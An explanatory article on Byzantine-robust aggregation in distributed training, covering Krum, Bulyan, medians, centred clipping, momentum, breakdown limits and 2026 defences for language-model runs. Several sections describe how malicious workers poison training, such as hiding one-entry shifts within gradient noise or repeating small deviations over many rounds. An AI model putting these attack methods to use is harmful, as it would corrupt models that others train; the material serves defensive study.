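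Krum's proof requires n > 2f + 2, or at least five workers if one is bad. The neighbours used to score each vector then include at least one honest vector, so bad vectors cannot be selected just because they are close to each other. The proof also requires the honest gradients to have little noise. With 128 workers and one bad one, the noise σ must be less than about a sixteenth of the true gradient's length. If σ is ten times the true gradient's length, each worker would need a batch about 26,000 times larger to meet this condition. Krum may still work with noisier gradients, but the proof no longer covers it. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) lists the low-noise requirement among several assumptions in earlier proofs that real training often violates.

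Krum's running time grows as n²·(d + log n) for n workers and d parameters, or essentially n²·d for a large model. Llama 3's 128 workers would form 8,128 pairs, and comparing the gradients in every pair would take roughly 10¹⁶ operations per step. Computing the gradients takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, by the common estimate of six per parameter and token. The comparisons therefore add little computation if many chips share the work, but bringing the gradients together to compare them is harder.

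MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores. With m = 4 in the example, it returns the exact mean of the four honest vectors.

Minimum-diameter averaging checks every group of n − f vectors and averages the one whose two most distant members are closest together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, calculate that 57 workers, 27 of them bad, form about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. At a billion groups per second, a single aggregation would take more than five months. With only one bad worker, however, the rule is practical because there are just n groups, one for each worker left out.

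### Why half the workers is the limit

The ceiling of one half that Davies and Gather proved for estimators applies here for the same reason: the workers' vectors alone don't reveal which half is honest. Bareilles and colleagues prove that every robust rule requires fewer than half of the workers to be malicious (n > 2f).

The limit does not apply to a server that has other evidence, such as the results of Gauntlet's loss test.

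### How a bounded error can still ruin a model

Krum can accept a vector that is badly wrong in a single entry. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in each of the d entries of an honest vector. The noise in the whole vector then has a typical length of σ = s·√d. Both vectors in an honest pair are noisy, so the squared distance between them is about 2σ².

Suppose a bad worker sends an accurate estimate of the true gradient with γ added to one entry. This vector's squared distance from an honest vector is about σ² + γ². If γ is less than σ, the bad vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another, so Krum selects it. With a million parameters, σ is 1,000 times s, so the bad worker can shift its chosen entry by almost 1,000 standard deviations, and Krum passes on the whole shift. To get an accurate estimate, the worker can read the other vectors or compute its own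 gradient on much more data.

El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that this leeway grows at least as fast as √d for the distance-based rules known in 2018. Their attack produced poor models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the harm depended on the learning rate. This is consistent with the proofs that training converges, because they guarantee only that training approaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. A neural network's loss has many such points, and some of them correspond to useless models.

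El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a remedy called Bulyan, which first runs another resistant rule, such as Krum, repeatedly to select n − 2f vectors. For each entry, it then takes the median of the selected vectors' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it, which excludes a single extreme value. They prove that this cuts the leeway to the order of 1/√d. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers, so tolerating one bad worker requires seven in total. With seven, it selects five vectors and averages three values per entry.

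### Small deviations that add up over many rounds

Instead of one large error, a worker can cause a small error in every entry and repeat it each round. Suppose the server uses the coordinate-wise median and a bad worker always sends very low values. By the influence function, this shifts each entry by about 1.25·s/n. The median's own random error is about 1.25·s/√n, which is larger, so the shift does not show in any one round. But random errors partly cancel over time, while the shift always has the same sign. If the honest gradients did not react, the totals after t rounds would be:

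accumulated shift ≈ 1.25·s·t/n

accumulated random error ≈ 1.25·s·√(t/n)

The shift is the larger of the two once t exceeds n. With 128 workers, it is ten times larger after 12,800 rounds.

In practice, the honest gradients oppose the model's drift. On a bowl-shaped loss, the model settles where they cancel the shift caused by the malicious worker. That point is further from the minimum when the bowl is flatter.

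Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published an attack based on this idea in 2019. In it, malicious workers cooperate to move the result while keeping every value they send within the normal spread of honest values. In a related attack, they send the mean of the honest gradients multiplied by a small negative number, such as −0.1.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects every method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum. For any such method, there is a problem with a bowl-shaped loss on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of bad workers and μ is the curvature of the loss.

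The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) bad workers for a run of t rounds, which is 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it does not cover a single bad worker. The calculation for the median shows that one worker can use the same mechanism, but with 128 workers its push is only about 1% of the noise in an honest entry.

### Momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each worker send a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

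m_i,new = β·m_i + (1 − β)·g_i

Independent noise partly cancels in this average. Its standard deviation falls to about 23% of a single gradient's with β = 0.9, and to about 7% with β = 0.99. A deviation that an attacker repeats in every round does not shrink, so the attacker has much less noise to hide it in.

Their second proposal is centred clipping. The server starts from a reference vector v, usually the previous round's result, and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

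v_new = v + (1/n)·Σ (m_i − v)·min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖)

In the five-worker example, let v be (1.1, 2.1) and τ be 0.5. The honest vectors are all within 0.5 of v, so they count in full, and their differences from v add up to (−0.4, −0.4). The bad vector is about 22.5 away, so the rule shortens its difference to (−0.22, −0.45). The result is

(1.1, 2.1) + (−0.62, −0.85)/5 ≈ (0.98, 1.93)

The bad worker can contribute at most τ/n = 0.1 to the result. Ordinary clipping before averaging, with a limit of 2.5, gave (0.58, 1.15) in the same example. Centred clipping does better here because honest vectors are closer to the previous result than to zero, so a smaller limit is enough. It also takes little computation, since the work grows with n instead of n².

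With momentum and a suitable rule, the theoretical bound on the squared gradient after T rounds shrinks as √((σ²/T)·(1/n + δ)). With one bad worker among n, δ is 1/n, so 1/n + δ is 2/n. Apart from constant factors, this slows training about as much as halving the number of workers. But those constants can be very large. The error bound for centred clipping contains a factor of 4,000, and its proof covers at most 10% bad workers.

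Farhadkhani and colleagues also object that centred clipping requires knowing the noise level in advance. They prove that momentum works with several other rules, including the median, the trimmed mean and a variant of Krum, as long as fewer than half the workers are bad. In their image-classification tests, a resistant rule alone or momentum alone did poorly against some of the four attacks, and combining them worked best.

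### What the rules cost when every worker is honest

Krum returns one worker's vector, so its variance is σ² instead of the mean's σ²/n. With 128 workers, its typical error is about 11 times that of the mean, because the other 127 gradients are used only to select that vector. MultiKrum avoids most of this extra error if it averages nearly all the vectors. On normally distributed data, the median is more precise than Krum but needs about 57% more workers than the mean for the same precision.

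Some rules are biased on skewed data, and adding workers removes noise but not this bias. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. If gradients had this distribution, their median would be 16% below the mean however many workers there were.

They also trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. All 16 workers were honest, and each computed its gradient on one image at a time. The median, the geometric median and Krum reached only about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so these rules kept selecting gradients from the common classes and treated the rest as outliers. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean reached higher accuracy.

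The problem is unusually severe with batches of one image, because a larger batch usually mixes several classes. Karimireddy and colleagues think medians and Krum may be adequate for standard image tasks with large batches, but they are more cautious about language tasks, where gradients often have heavy tails.

### When honest workers' data differ

Honest workers can also send different gradients because they hold different data, and then no rule can avoid some error. Suppose four workers send 0, one sends 1, and one of the five is bad. If the bad worker sent the 1, all the honest workers sent 0, so a robust rule must return 0. If the bad worker sent a 0 instead, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule receives the same inputs in both cases, so it returns 0 again and misses the honest mean by 0.25.

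Bareilles and colleagues use such worst cases to define a rule's robustness coefficient κ*. It is the largest possible value of

‖F − h‖² / (average of ‖g_i − h‖² over the honest workers)

where h is the honest mean. In the example, the ratio is 0.25²/0.1875 = 1/3. In general, κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule.

Differences in data can also lower the share of bad workers that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) assumes that the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and h is at most G² + B²·‖h‖². G covers differences that persist even when h is zero, and B covers those that grow with h. Under this assumption, the breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²) instead of 1/2.

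| B | Breakdown point | Fewest workers that can tolerate one bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/11 | 12 |
| 10 | 1/102 | 103 |

In a company's data centre, all the workers can draw their batches from the same shuffled data, which keeps G and B small. The problem is worst in federated learning, where workers such as people's phones hold very different data and malicious participants are also easiest to imagine.

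El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue more broadly that large models trained on user data cannot be both highly accurate and secure. A gradient computed on m examples typically misses its expected value by s·√(d/m), where s is here the noise per entry for one example. In a large model, the number of parameters d far exceeds the number of examples any one user has, so honest users' gradients would differ greatly even if they all wrote alike. The argument rests on the paper's unproved but plausible claim that secure training is unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean robustly. It is also less relevant to a single faulty machine in a data centre, where a worker can use large batches and the operator controls the data.

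### Combining a resistant rule with all-reduce

In a ring all-reduce, workers mostly receive sums, which a rule that compares individual vectors cannot use. In a butterfly all-reduce, each of the n workers splits its gradient into n parts and sends part j to worker j. Worker j receives everyone's values for part j separately, combines them and sends the result to all the others. Each worker sends about as much data as in a ring, so using a coordinate-wise median would add little traffic.

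Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, used it to train without any trusted server. Their system guards against both false gradients and false sums:

1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so anyone can recompute its gradient. Before exchanging parts, every worker publishes hashes (short fingerprints) of its own.
2. Each worker combines its part by centred clipping and publishes a hash of the result.
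3. The workers then jointly draw a random direction and publish how far each clipped difference points along it. These numbers must add up to zero if the clipping was correct.
4. Randomly chosen validators each recompute one other worker's gradient. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation, and the group bans whichever of the two lied.

Random checks will probably miss an attacker that sends only one false vector, but clipping limits the damage that vector can do. If the attacker keeps sending false vectors, the checks are likely to catch it. With 16 workers, seven of them malicious, and one uniformly chosen validator per step, an honest validator checks any given attacker about once every 27 steps.

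Gorbunov and colleagues tested seven attackers among 16 workers. On CIFAR-10, the other workers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. One validator was enough against every attack except Baruch and colleagues' attack, which required two validators, an eighth of the computing power. Without attackers, the system's final accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of ordinary averaging, while training with the coordinate-wise median failed to converge.

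They then trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, again with seven malicious workers out of 16. The attackers reversed their gradients, used false labels or sent large vectors in a random direction. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but it recovered in much less time than training to the same point from scratch would have taken. Without attackers, the loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary averaging. They did not test ALBERT against attacks that hide small deviations in the noise, because those attacks would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step, so the only evidence on them comes from the CIFAR-10 results.

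The method requires every worker to have access to all the training data, so it does not suit private data on phones. Resistant rules also conflict with secure aggregation, which hides the separate vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a single step of centred clipping is compatible with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences. But each participant would then have to clip its own difference, and the server would need cryptographic proof that it had done so.

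### Computing the same gradient more than once

With redundancy, the server doesn't have to tell a false gradient from an unusual one. If three workers compute the gradient on the same examples and at most one is bad, at least two will send the same vector, and the server can use that vector. Different groups of three can have completely different data without causing any error. But this takes three times as much computation, and the honest workers in each group must get results that are identical to the last bit. In general, outvoting f bad workers takes 2f + 1 copies of each computation.

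*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (Li, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. The training data is divided into as many subsets as there are workers. Each worker computes the gradients on several subsets and sends their average, and the server combines these averages with a resistant rule. Because the assignments overlap, honest workers send more similar vectors. For example, if four of five subsets have a gradient of 0 and the fifth has a gradient of 1, honest workers with one subset each send 0 or 1, while honest workers with two subsets each send 0 or 0.5.

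| Subsets per worker | What the workers send if all are honest | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.2 from every worker | 0 |

Computation grows in proportion to the number of subsets per worker. Every worker must also have the whole data set, a limitation shared with the method of Gorbunov and colleagues.

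### Theory and tests in 2026

For years, many practitioners preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it did better in experiments, although nobody had proved it robust. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof in 2026. Their title mentions "an optimal notion of robustness", but this refers to the coefficient κ* and does not mean that MultiKrum is the best possible rule. For one bad worker among 128, their formulas give:

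| Rule | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any robust rule | 0.008 | – |
| Krum | 0.98 | 5.9 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 127 vectors | 0.03 | 1.3 |

MultiKrum could therefore be far more robust than Krum, but the ranges overlap, so these bounds do not show whether it is in this case. MultiKrum's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 40.

Malinovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for Muon, a newer optimiser. The guarantee allows honest workers to have different data, but it includes an error that does not vanish however long training lasts. They tested the method on a language model with 38 million parameters, trained on short stories. Under attack, the model predicted text better when trained with Muon than with plain or normalised gradient descent.

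Some tests use larger, pretrained models. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests its defence on language models with 0.5 and 1.2 billion parameters, which simulated participants adapt to classify text. Adapting a model this way is much less demanding than training one from scratch.

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, may be the largest language model trained with a resistant rule, depending on whether its scoring and limits on update length count as one. The proofs above do not cover these practical safeguards.

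Other open runs rely more on controlling who takes part. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed machines trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. Machines holding the same layers periodically averaged a small part of their weights, and a gatekeeper verified the software of each machine that joined. An average of weights is as vulnerable to one false vector as an average of gradients, so the gatekeeper protects the model only if machines keep running the verified software after they join.
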